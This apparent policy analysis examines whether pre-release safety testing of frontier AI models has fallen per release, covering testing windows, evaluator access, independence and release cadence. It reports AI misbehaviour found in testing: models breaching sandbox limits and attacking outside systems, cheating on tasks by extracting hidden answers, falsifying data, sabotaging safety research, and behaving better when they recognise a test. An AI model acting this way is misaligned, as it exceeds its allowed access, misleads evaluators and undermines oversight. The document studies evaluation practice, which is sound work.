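# Why scrutiny per release can fall as AI systems grow more consequential

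## What is scrutiny per release, and why would it be expected to rise with the stakes?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new one for dangerous abilities before they release it. In April 2025, a person involved in testing o3, a model OpenAI was about to launch, told the *Financial Times*, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important," as quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. OpenAI disagreed. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI pointed to the time it had saved by automating tests, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

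The tester was comparing scrutiny per release with the stakes. Scrutiny per release is the time and effort spent checking one release, together with the checkers' access, independence and power to stop the launch. The stakes are the harm that could follow if a released system fails or someone misuses it. Most people would expect the two to rise together, just as a road bridge gets more inspection than a garden footbridge. If the tester was right, scrutiny had fallen at one of the leading AI companies while the stakes had risen.

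### Who checks a release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts systems as frontier if they are no more than a year behind the best. A release makes such a model, or an updated version of it, available to customers.

The developer's own teams run pre-deployment evaluations, which are tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour. The teams might check whether the model can help a novice make a pathogen, whether it can break into a computer network, or whether it deceives the people supervising it. Outside organisations that specialise in this work, such as METR and Apollo Research, also test some models, as do government institutes. The American and British AI safety institutes both tested OpenAI's o1 on practical research tasks in biology, and NIST, the US standards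 agency, published an overview of the American results.

After a launch, the developer reports its tests and safeguards in a system card. Most leading developers have also published a frontier safety framework, a policy on which capabilities call for which tests and safeguards. These policies rest on capability thresholds, which are defined levels of dangerous ability at which stricter requirements apply. According to Fortune's summary (2026), when an OpenAI model reaches the level the company calls "High", OpenAI's policy calls for tighter security, safeguards against misuse by outsiders, and protection against deceptive behaviour by the model during heavy internal use. Developers have kept considerable freedom over outside testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes policy passages in which Anthropic provides for such testing "as appropriate"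 and OpenAI "when available and feasible".

Releases are easy to count, but some of the risk arises before release. In 2026, OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final checkpoint, the last version of a model saved before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test at that stage could have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. A developer could therefore check every release carefully and still leave an important part of the risk unexamined.

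### The parts of scrutiny

Scrutiny has several parts, and one can grow while another shrinks.

Calendar time is the easiest part of scrutiny to observe. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, evaluators with one to three weeks of access mostly apply existing tests and basic prompting, and often find only the obvious weaknesses. With more time, they can design tests for the particular model, fix the ones that break, and repeat runs until the results are statistically solid.

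That comparison assumes constant staffing, so that more days mean more expert hours. If staffing changes, a shorter test period can include more hours of work. Two testers working 40-hour weeks for four weeks put in 320 hours, while ten testers put in 400 hours in a single week. The shorter period still limits work that has to happen in sequence, because a tester who needs Monday's result to design Tuesday's experiment gains little from nine colleagues. Automation further weakens the link between calendar time and effort, since a machine can run overnight tests that once took a person a week, provided that someone has already worked out what to test for.

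Depth of access determines what an evaluator can see. With black-box access, evaluators send the model queries and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and may include permission to train the model further on the evaluators' own data. White-box access exposes the whole model, including the internal activations that produce each answer. The difference matters most when a model declines a dangerous request, because a tester who can only query the finished product may be unable to tell whether the model lacks the ability or has it but was trained to refuse. Testing a version without the refusal training, or retraining the model, often reveals a hidden ability.

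Outside scrutiny has recently increased by this measure. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, but Mowshowitz judges in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

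A checker is independent if it can reach an unwelcome conclusion without suffering for it. A company's own teams know a model best but are the least independent, and Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust firms "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. Over a hundred people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which states that frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or offer it payment that depends on what it finds.

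An evaluator may have time, access and independence but no power to stop a launch. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues list options for escalating a serious finding. These range from no formal procedure, through a senior employee responsible for safety or the board of directors, to a government body. None of them gives the evaluator a veto, so the finding's effect depends on the person who receives it and could act on it.

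Finally, publication determines whether anyone else can judge the work. Two METR publications from the autumn of 2026 show that evaluators can be given more access but less freedom to publish what they find. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published about two weeks later, the evaluators saw far more, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the ground that it could help rival developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose whether they depended on the redacted evidence, so readers knew where they had to take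 its word. Neither document was a check on a single release, but the same trade-off could arise in one, because more of what evaluators see is secret when they look deeper.

### Three claims about decline

The claim that AI companies test less than they used to can mean at least three things. Scrutiny per release falls when the average release gets less checking. Total scrutiny falls when a developer and its outside evaluators do less checking over a year. Scrutiny falls relative to the stakes when it grows more slowly than the harm a failure could do.

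If a developer ships two models a year and spends 1,000 expert hours scrutinizing each, it spends 2,000 hours a year in total. If it moves to ten models a year at 400 hours each, scrutiny per release falls by 60 percent, while the yearly total doubles to 4,000 hours. If it instead keeps to two models and spends 2,000 hours on each, both scrutiny per release and the yearly total double. But if the possible harm from a failure grows tenfold over the same period, the developer does only a fifth as much checking per unit of possible harm as it did before.

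The claims also need different evidence. Test durations and staffing for individual models help assess scrutiny per release. Assessing total scrutiny would require budgets and headcounts, which outsiders seldom see. A claim about scrutiny relative to the stakes requires an estimate of the stakes, which is the hardest of these to get. The o3 tester's remark was about testing per model, set against the models' growing importance, so it could be true even if OpenAI had spent more on safety testing overall than ever before.

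### A benchmark

The expectation that scrutiny should rise with the stakes follows from a common way of judging risk. Safety-critical industries combine the severity of an accident with its likelihood, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes. Let H be the harm if a release fails, p the probability that it fails, and R the largest expected harm that a society will accept from one release. Expected harm is p × H, so the highest acceptable probability of failure is

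p = R/H.

If H grows tenfold and R stays where it is, p has to fall to a tenth.

Regulators in other industries set limits that follow this pattern. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. These limits apply per hour or per year, so an equivalent limit for each AI release would depend on the number of releases. If a society accepts a yearly expected harm B and a developer makes n equally risky releases a year, each release may contribute an expected harm of only B/n. If a failure would cause harm H, its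 acceptable probability per release is B/(nH). To keep its yearly risk the same, a developer that goes from two releases a year to ten must make each one one-fifth as likely to fail.

A lower p also requires stronger evidence. Suppose society accepts an expected harm of $1 million per release, one candidate model in 20 has a flaw that would cause the harm H, and the developer holds back every model in which testers find the flaw. If testers miss a share m of such flaws, the probability that a model that passes testing has the flaw is 0.05m / (0.05m + 0.95). Setting this equal to the acceptable p gives the share of flaws that testing has to catch.

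| Harm if the release fails (H) | Acceptable probability of failure (p) | Share of flaws that testing must catch |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1 in 100 | about 81% |
| $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | about 98% |
| $10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | about 99.8% |

At the lowest stakes, a fairly ordinary round of tests might be enough. At the highest, testers must catch all but about two flaws in a thousand. More hours of the same tests are unlikely to achieve that, because the remaining flaws are the ones those tests cannot detect. Finding them takes other methods and often deeper access. The calculation is also valid only if someone can stop a flawed model from being released, because a flaw that testers find still does harm if the developer ships the model anyway.

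Testing is only one way to reach a lower p. A developer could also build models that are less likely to have the flaw, or add safeguards that keep the flaw from doing damage. It could then rely less on its final tests, though it would still need good evidence that these measures worked.

The formula leaves out benefits, the cost of precautions, and uncertainty, which Koessler and colleagues say a real limit would also have to account for. Benefits matter because a society may accept a higher R, meaning more expected harm, from a model expected to do more good. If R and H both rise tenfold, the acceptable probability does not change. This is probably the best reason to doubt that scrutiny must rise with capability, but it holds only if the benefits grow about as fast as the possible harm.

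Delay can also do harm, for instance by holding back a model that would help defenders repair insecure software. Another week of testing is worthwhile if it prevents more expected harm than the delay causes. If a week of testing lowers p by a tenth of a percentage point, expected harm falls by $1 million when H is $1 billion, and by $10 million when H is $10 billion. Higher stakes therefore favour longer testing, unless the harm of waiting rises just as quickly.

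Uncertainty about H is mostly a reason for more caution. Suppose a failure has a 90 percent chance of costing $100 million and a 10 percent chance of costing $10 billion. A developer that planned for the most likely cost would accept a failure probability of 1 in 100. But the average cost is $1.09 billion, for which the acceptable probability is about 1 in 1,090, so the developer would be accepting roughly eleven times too much risk.

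Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that AI companies did not seem to have set limits of this kind. They recommended that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because estimates of AI risk were still too unreliable to decide a launch. The benchmark is therefore useful mainly for judging which direction scrutiny should move, and roughly how far, since there is no exact figure to look up.

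Three mechanisms could instead lead a developer to scrutinize each release less as the stakes rise. When a company releases models more often without adding testers to match, each model gets less of their time. After repeated launches without a visible disaster, managers may conclude that they had been testing more than they needed to. And as customers, investors and the company's own revenue come to depend on the next model, delaying or stopping a launch costs more.

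## Has the testing of AI models fallen per release?

Testing has fallen by one measure, the time allowed for it before release. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for about six months before launching it in March 2023, while outside evaluators of recent models have mostly had between three days and three weeks. But most of that drop had happened by the autumn of 2024, and testing periods have both lengthened and shortened since. Developers have also added a great deal of their own testing, and a few outside evaluators can see much more of a model than before.

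### How long outside evaluators have had

OpenAI's early releases were slow. In 2019 it published GPT-2 in stages, starting with the smallest version in February and ending with the full model in November, to give itself and others time to look for misuse. For GPT-4, it began recruiting outside experts to probe the model in August 2022, about seven months before launch.

An access window is the time an outside evaluator has with a model before its release. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the windows that developers and evaluators have disclosed. miclchen used an AI model for the research and checked only some entries by hand, but original documents support several of the entries. METR received GPT-4.5 a week before release and, according to its GPT-5 report, GPT-5 four weeks before. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6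 confirms that the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, had three working days to test the model. The table adds two later models, using METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Time with the model before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Experts recruited by OpenAI | About 7 months from first recruitment to launch; individual access not stated |
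| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Experts recruited by OpenAI | About 2.5 months, inferred from dates |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About 1 week |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of testing |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
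| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | METR | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

GPT-4's seven months is not directly comparable with most of the later figures, because it runs from OpenAI's first recruiting to the launch, while most of the others cover one organisation's work on one model. Following the same evaluator across models is fairer. METR had 6 days with o1-preview and 7 with GPT-4.5, then two to three weeks with o3, three weeks with GPT-5 and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its time per OpenAI model at least doubled between autumn 2024 and autumn 2025.

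Other evaluators fared worse. The UK institute and Apollo each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The institute had eight days with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. Apollo received Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch but declined to give a formal assessment, and it had three days with Astra. For both organisations, the latest testing period was the shortest or close to it.

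Almost all of these windows are short by current standards. Under the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks and test methods, according to miclchen. Of the windows since o1-preview, only GPT-5's might be long enough. METR got that model on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before the launch on 7 August, but spent about three weeks on the evaluation.

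Meanwhile, the stakes rose. Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Apollo had three days to test it, less than half the time METR had with GPT-4.5, a much weaker model. Even if every evaluator had been given a week with each model since 2024, testing time would have fallen relative to the stakes.

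### What the testers report

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that testers had a few days to evaluate o3, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to The Decoder. At least one evaluator, METR, had longer and worked on o3 for two to three weeks. The newspaper's sources also complained that the testing lacked depth. OpenAI had committed to testing whether someone could adapt its models for purposes such as making biological weapons. Such tests need purpose-built datasets, fine-tuning (further training of the model on those data) and outside experts. According to the report, OpenAI had done them only on older, less capable models. Its safety report on o3-mini included a result of this kind for GPT-4o but for no newer model. OpenAI replied that no standard required fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

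OpenAI has since addressed part of that complaint by giving SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, a "helpful-only" checkpoint of Astra, which lacks the usual refusals. This makes refusals less likely to hide an ability from testers. Testing this version is still weaker than fine-tuning the model on biological data, which a determined attacker could do and which might give the model abilities it lacked.

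In July 2026, some evaluators were still complaining, in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they were getting far less time before releases, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share one connection to the model with other testers, and the developer capped the number of queries it would accept, so they could not run large tests in the time they had. Costs were rising too. A company had asked Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation firm EquiStamp, for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, built on unpublished software flaws. He said that to build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

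Unlike the table, these accounts explain why a testing window of a given length may now yield less. Evaluators of a more capable model need harder tasks, longer runs and more computing, so a week in 2026 covers a smaller share of what they want to check than a week in 2024 did. The accounts are weaker evidence that the windows themselves have shortened, because Axios did not name the testers who had lost time or the models involved, and evaluators have an interest in longer access. Still, the latest figures for Apollo and the UK institute are consistent with the accounts.

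### What the dates leave out

The table covers only testing windows whose length someone disclosed, and those may not be typical. The real average is shorter if developers prefer to publish long windows, and longer if evaluators mention a window mainly to explain why their results are limited. The data also come almost entirely from two companies. miclchen has one entry for Google, whose outside testers had Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks" in 2024, and none for Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer.

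Testers may spend only part of an access period testing, and the number of tests they can run also depends on the throughput they are given. METR shared preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before the launch, and it is unclear whether METR could still use the model after that. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, had a one-week window for Claude Opus 4.5, including at least two or three days of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). OpenAI gave Apollo high-throughput access to Astra for two of its three days, which may allow more test runs than a week on a shared, capped connection.

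Outsiders have also tested models that differed from the ones customers received. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and the UK institute tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.6, though the institute later confirmed that its findings seemed to hold for the final model. A former technical employee of OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that testing intermediate checkpoints was bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models.

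Early testing leaves more of the released system untested when the developer changes its safeguards in response to what testers find. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), experts at the UK institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a method that gets past the safeguards on many different forbidden requests. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside red-teamers had confirmed this for serious hacking requests. But the institute could not properly test the final configuration, so it could not tell whether the fix worked.

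### The developers' own testing

Most checking happens inside the companies, where the record suggests that testing per release has increased. Anthropic described its safety evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6 as the most comprehensive it had attempted. As part of that evaluation, an earlier Claude model ran about 2,400 automated investigations, probing the new model for bad behaviour and scoring the results.

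OpenAI's testing of Astra was larger still in some respects. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff to estimate how Astra would have behaved on them. It also ran an automated search for jailbreaks. One measured part of that search took the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, a standard AI chip, not counting the computing for the attacking models. Four private firms then tried to break the safeguards by hand and with automated tools, and OpenAI showed them which layer had blocked each attempt.

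A large in-house effort can still miss things that a different tester would think to look for. OpenAI took the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym and planted a second target nearby that the model had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4 percent of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI warned that this result might not carry over to other settings.

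The UK institute then built its own test, modelled on recent cases of AI models attacking real open-source software projects. It gave Astra a difficult hacking challenge in a simulated environment where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by submitting malicious code to an unrelated project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

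Astra often wrote in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, so the institute could not tell how the model would act in a real one. Even so, the institute had found a kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI's own test had not triggered. Spending more computing on OpenAI's test would probably not have helped, since Astra had already passed it without failing once.

Short testing windows also limited what the outside testers could conclude. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, at the two highest reasoning settings, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41 to 51 percent of samples, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Given this awareness and the limited window, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. The UK institute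 also reported having limited time to study how well humans could monitor Astra, and it did not complete the part on longer tasks.

Time pressure affects in-house teams as well. Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it, analyse results and fix problems "under time pressure". This saved time but made the testing partly dependent on the model being tested, and a misaligned model could use that role to influence its own evaluation. Anthropic thought the risk was small in this case because it had found no sign of dangerous goals in the model. But it expected the problem to grow, because hurried teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

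### How much evaluators can see

Some evaluators now have far better access than they had in early 2025. For GPT-4.5, METR had an earlier checkpoint for a week and some background and technical information. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual refusals. METR also received the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire about its practices and shared information about incidents inside the company.

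METR made good use of that access but did not get a firm measurement of the model's ability. It measures ability by "time horizon", the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400) if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

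METR did not consider any of these numbers robust, but it judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based partly on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The incident reports were more informative because they showed that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model misbehaving in fairly obvious ways. METR took this as a sign that the company would probably notice something worse. An evaluator with only the finished model could not have drawn that conclusion. METR added that evaluators would need deep access to internal systems to check whether later models were just getting better at evading the monitors, which traditional pre-release tests do not provide.

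### Do longer documents mean better checks?

System cards have grown very long. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 runs to more than 200 pages, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, runs to more than 300. Readers can learn far more from these cards than from a short launch announcement, but page counts are a poor measure of how much a model was checked. More than 50 pages of the Fable 5 card report performance on ordinary tasks such as coding and financial analysis, and over 30 more concern the model's welfare.

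Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 was published less than three months after the Fable 5 card and is about a third shorter. Its chapter on alignment fell from about 119 pages to 49. This may be partly because the new card updates a separate risk report that Anthropic had published in August, so the same amount of checking could fill fewer pages. However, the new card has no equivalent of the Fable 5 card's four sections on tests by the UK institute, and this difference does reflect a lost check. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic kept the new model from the institute's pre-release testing. METR still tested both models.

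*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by researchers at the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, compares the Fable 5 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It reports that outsiders cannot reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results, because the results depend on internal test software, very large amounts of computing power or settings that the public version of the model does not offer. The researchers found similar practices at the other companies, and they credited Anthropic with giving more detail than its competitors on how its models compare with others and on contamination, which occurs when test questions leak into the training data. But Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination that its earlier cards included.

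They most sharply criticized Anthropic for putting a reassuring headline on the UK institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The Simula team saw comparable declines in the documentation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A shorter card might have omitted such a result, so length has some value. But the reader of a 300-page card has to find the result and then notice that it is played down in the summary.

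Simula studied only documents, so its comparison cannot settle whether the tests got better or worse. It does weaken the case that longer cards mean better testing, because much of the added material consists of results that outsiders cannot verify.

Anthropic also published separate risk reports in February and August 2026. They assess the company's models and practices at a given time, so they add to total scrutiny but not necessarily to the scrutiny of any one release. They can also change the verdict on later models. After the August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" instead of "very low", because incidents during hacking tests had made the company less certain.

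### Independence and the power to stop a launch

Outside evaluators still work largely at the developers' discretion. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily and that "you have to stay on their good side". He thought this explained the short testing windows and limited connections. Deeper access can come with conditions, as it did in METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information. OpenAI's review did not lead METR to change any of its conclusions, but METR still told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

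The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a new edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their systems approached specified danger levels. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the best grade was Anthropic's C+, followed by a C each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

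The grades are weak evidence about testing, because the reviewers relied largely on published policies and disclosures, and four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. Several reviewers were also well-known critics of the industry. Mistral, a French company with a failing grade, objected that the method penalised developers who publish their models for others to inspect. The finding about pause commitments is more reliable than the grades, because anyone can compare a company's old policy with its new one.

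Companies are sometimes stricter than their policies require. OpenAI delayed Astra earlier in 2026 because of its hacking ability, according to The Next Web (2026), and then released it in stages. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI also introduced alignment tests that Astra models had to pass before its staff could use them widely as coding agents. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners, as it had done with Claude Mythos Preview. In each case, though, the developer itself decided whether to delay or restrict the model.

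### A verdict for each part

| Part of scrutiny | Change per release | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators' time | Much shorter than for GPT-4; mixed since late 2024, with some of the shortest windows in 2026 | Moderate; disclosures are few and uneven |
| Effort | Up inside the leading companies; unknown for outsiders | Fairly high for automated testing, low for expert hours |
| Access | Deeper for a few evaluators, especially METR; lost for the UK institute at Anthropic | High for these cases, low for the industry |
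| Independence | Little sign of improvement | Moderate |
| Power to stop a launch | Weaker in company policies, though companies still delay or restrict some models | Moderate |
| Publication | Much more than a few years ago, but many results remain impossible to reproduce | High for Anthropic, moderate for others |

The o3 tester's remark is therefore true of the time outsiders get, at least when measured from GPT-4. It is probably not true of the total amount of testing at the leading companies. Developers control most of that testing and increasingly automate it. It is harder to judge whether the total has kept pace with the stakes. OpenAI ran more tests on Astra, its most dangerous release up to then, than any outsider could have, but Apollo had too little time to say whether the good results meant much.

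## How does a faster release schedule reduce the testing of each model?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together released about six frontier models in 2023 and at least 25 in 2026, up to late November. If the testing teams had stayed the same size, each model would now get about a quarter of the attention a model got in 2023. The teams have probably grown, and machines do more of the testing. But a thorough test of one model has become more expensive, and companies treat some releases as too minor to need one.

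### How many models the companies release

In the counts below, a release is a day on which a company first offers customers, even a selected group, a general-purpose model with a new name or version number. Models launched on the same day count as one release. A preview counts, but its later general release does not. The counts exclude each company's smallest models (such as Anthropic's Haiku), models whose weights anyone can download, and models specialised for coding, images, speech or robotics.

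| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 2024 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2025 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 16 |
| 2026, to late November | At least 4 | 12 | 9 | At least 25 |

Most of the release dates come from the companies. Anthropic lists its launches in its *Release notes* and *Claude Platform release notes*, and Google keeps a changelog for developers who use its Gemini models. The count of OpenAI's 2026 releases comes from *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the system card for GPT-6 Astra and an entry for GPT-6.1 in the company's release notes. The true number is probably higher, since OpenAI went from GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Several dates for 2023 and 2024 come from AI News Today and ScriptByAI's *Anthropic Claude Timeline*.

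These numbers depend on the counting rule. This one omits Anthropic's October 2024 upgrade of Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the company kept the old name. It includes Google's Flash models, which are faster and cheaper than the flagship. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reports that Google released four of these between May and September 2026 but did not release Gemini 3.5 Pro, the flagship it had promised for June. Excluding the Flash models would reduce Google's 2026 total from nine to five.

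Google then sped up releases of its top models too. It released four Gemini 4 models (Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) within seven weeks in the autumn, and Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks models, noted that Google was still accelerating. According to Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2*, Google had decided to ship new models and updates almost monthly to counter the rapid releases of OpenAI and Anthropic.

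Anthropic's 12 releases in 2026 came 25 days apart on average. An outside evaluator who spent the European code's 20 business days (28 calendar days) on each model would usually still be testing one when the next arrived, and would have had no time to test other companies' models.

Releases also cluster, so a yearly average understates the pressure on evaluators at the busiest times. Between 22 September and 26 October, Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Google launched Gemini 4 Argon, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Terra. An evaluator working with all three companies would have faced five launches in under five weeks.

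### Hours per release

Suppose a testing team of about seven full-time people works a total of 12,000 hours a year. The team can spend 3,000 hours on each model if there are four releases a year, but only 750 if there are 16.

Some of that time goes on setup, before anyone learns much about the model. Testers have to connect the model to their software, find the settings and prompts that bring out its abilities, and fix tests that break. If setup takes 400 hours per model, the time left for testing each one falls much faster than the number of releases rises.

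| Releases a year | Hours per release | Hours left after setup | Testing hours in the whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3,000 | 2,600 | 10,400 |
| 8 | 1,500 | 1,100 | 8,800 |
| 16 | 750 | 350 | 5,600 |
| 30 | 400 | 0 | 0 |

Going from four releases a year to 16 cuts the testing of each model by 87 percent. It also cuts the total testing per year almost in half, because the team spends more of its time on setup. At 30 releases a year, setup would take all of the team's time and leave none for testing.

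A company could keep 2,600 testing hours per model by hiring. At 16 releases a year, it would need 48,000 hours a year for setup and testing, or four times the staff. It could also make up the loss without hiring, by reusing setup work and automating tests. If most of the setup carries over from one model to the next, so that each needs only 100 new hours, the team has 650 hours left to test each model. If automation then lets testers do four times as much in an hour, they can do as much testing in those 650 hours as they previously did in 2,600.

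The leading companies reuse much of their safety work from earlier releases. OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), predicts that most releases will need few new safeguards, and little new testing of those safeguards, beyond what earlier releases had. Anthropic puts much of its general analysis into periodic risk reports, so the system card for a new model can focus on what has changed. Work on successive models can also overlap. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 only nine weeks after GPT-5.5, but still reported spending "multiple weeks" attacking and strengthening its safeguards.

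Outside evaluators benefit less from these savings. They work with several developers' systems, often cannot start until a developer gives them access, and have fewer people to spread across overlapping launches. Reusing old tests also helps only while they remain informative.

### Why each model costs more to test

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that the results no longer separate a stronger model from a weaker one. Claude Opus 4.6 saturated all of Anthropic's hacking tests in early 2026. It solved nearly all the hacking challenges in Cybench when given 30 attempts. Anthropic's staff had also seen signs of hacking ability that the tests did not capture. The company concluded that it could no longer use those tests to track progress and needed harder ones. Its policy set no formal threshold for hacking, so the saturated tests did not prevent the launch.

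Opus 4.6 also exceeded most of Anthropic's thresholds on short AI research tasks. To argue that the model could not replace a junior researcher, the company had to rely largely on judgment, including a survey of its own staff. In biology, Anthropic said it had ruled out dangerous capabilities less clearly than it would have liked. Rerunning a saturated test takes little effort, but replacing it takes experts months of work.

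Cisco built its own benchmark in 2026 because it couldn't find a good way to measure its new security models, according to Axios. When Chris Canal of EquiStamp explained how much it would cost to buy unpublished software flaws for a harder hacking test, one AI company suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. That would be cheaper, but the model would be practising on software that people depend on.

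A launch schedule can leave too little time to build a new test, as happened when Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Apollo received early checkpoints on 24 and 26 January 2026, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo found no extreme misbehaviour in preliminary tests. But the outputs so often included remarks that the model was probably being evaluated that Apollo thought its existing tests could reveal little about how the model would behave elsewhere. Better experiments would have taken significant time. Apollo therefore gave no formal assessment, and agreed with Anthropic on a statement that Apollo's work was not evidence for or against the model's alignment.

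The UK AI Security Institute got a different result in its three days. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3 percent of interactions, compared with 11 percent for Opus 4.5. But when the institute showed the model two conversations and asked which was a test, it chose correctly 80 percent of the time, up from 72 percent for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 was apparently better at recognising tests but, at least in the institute's scenarios, less likely to mention them. Explaining why Apollo saw the model mention evaluation so much more often would have taken further experiments, and neither evaluator had much time for them.

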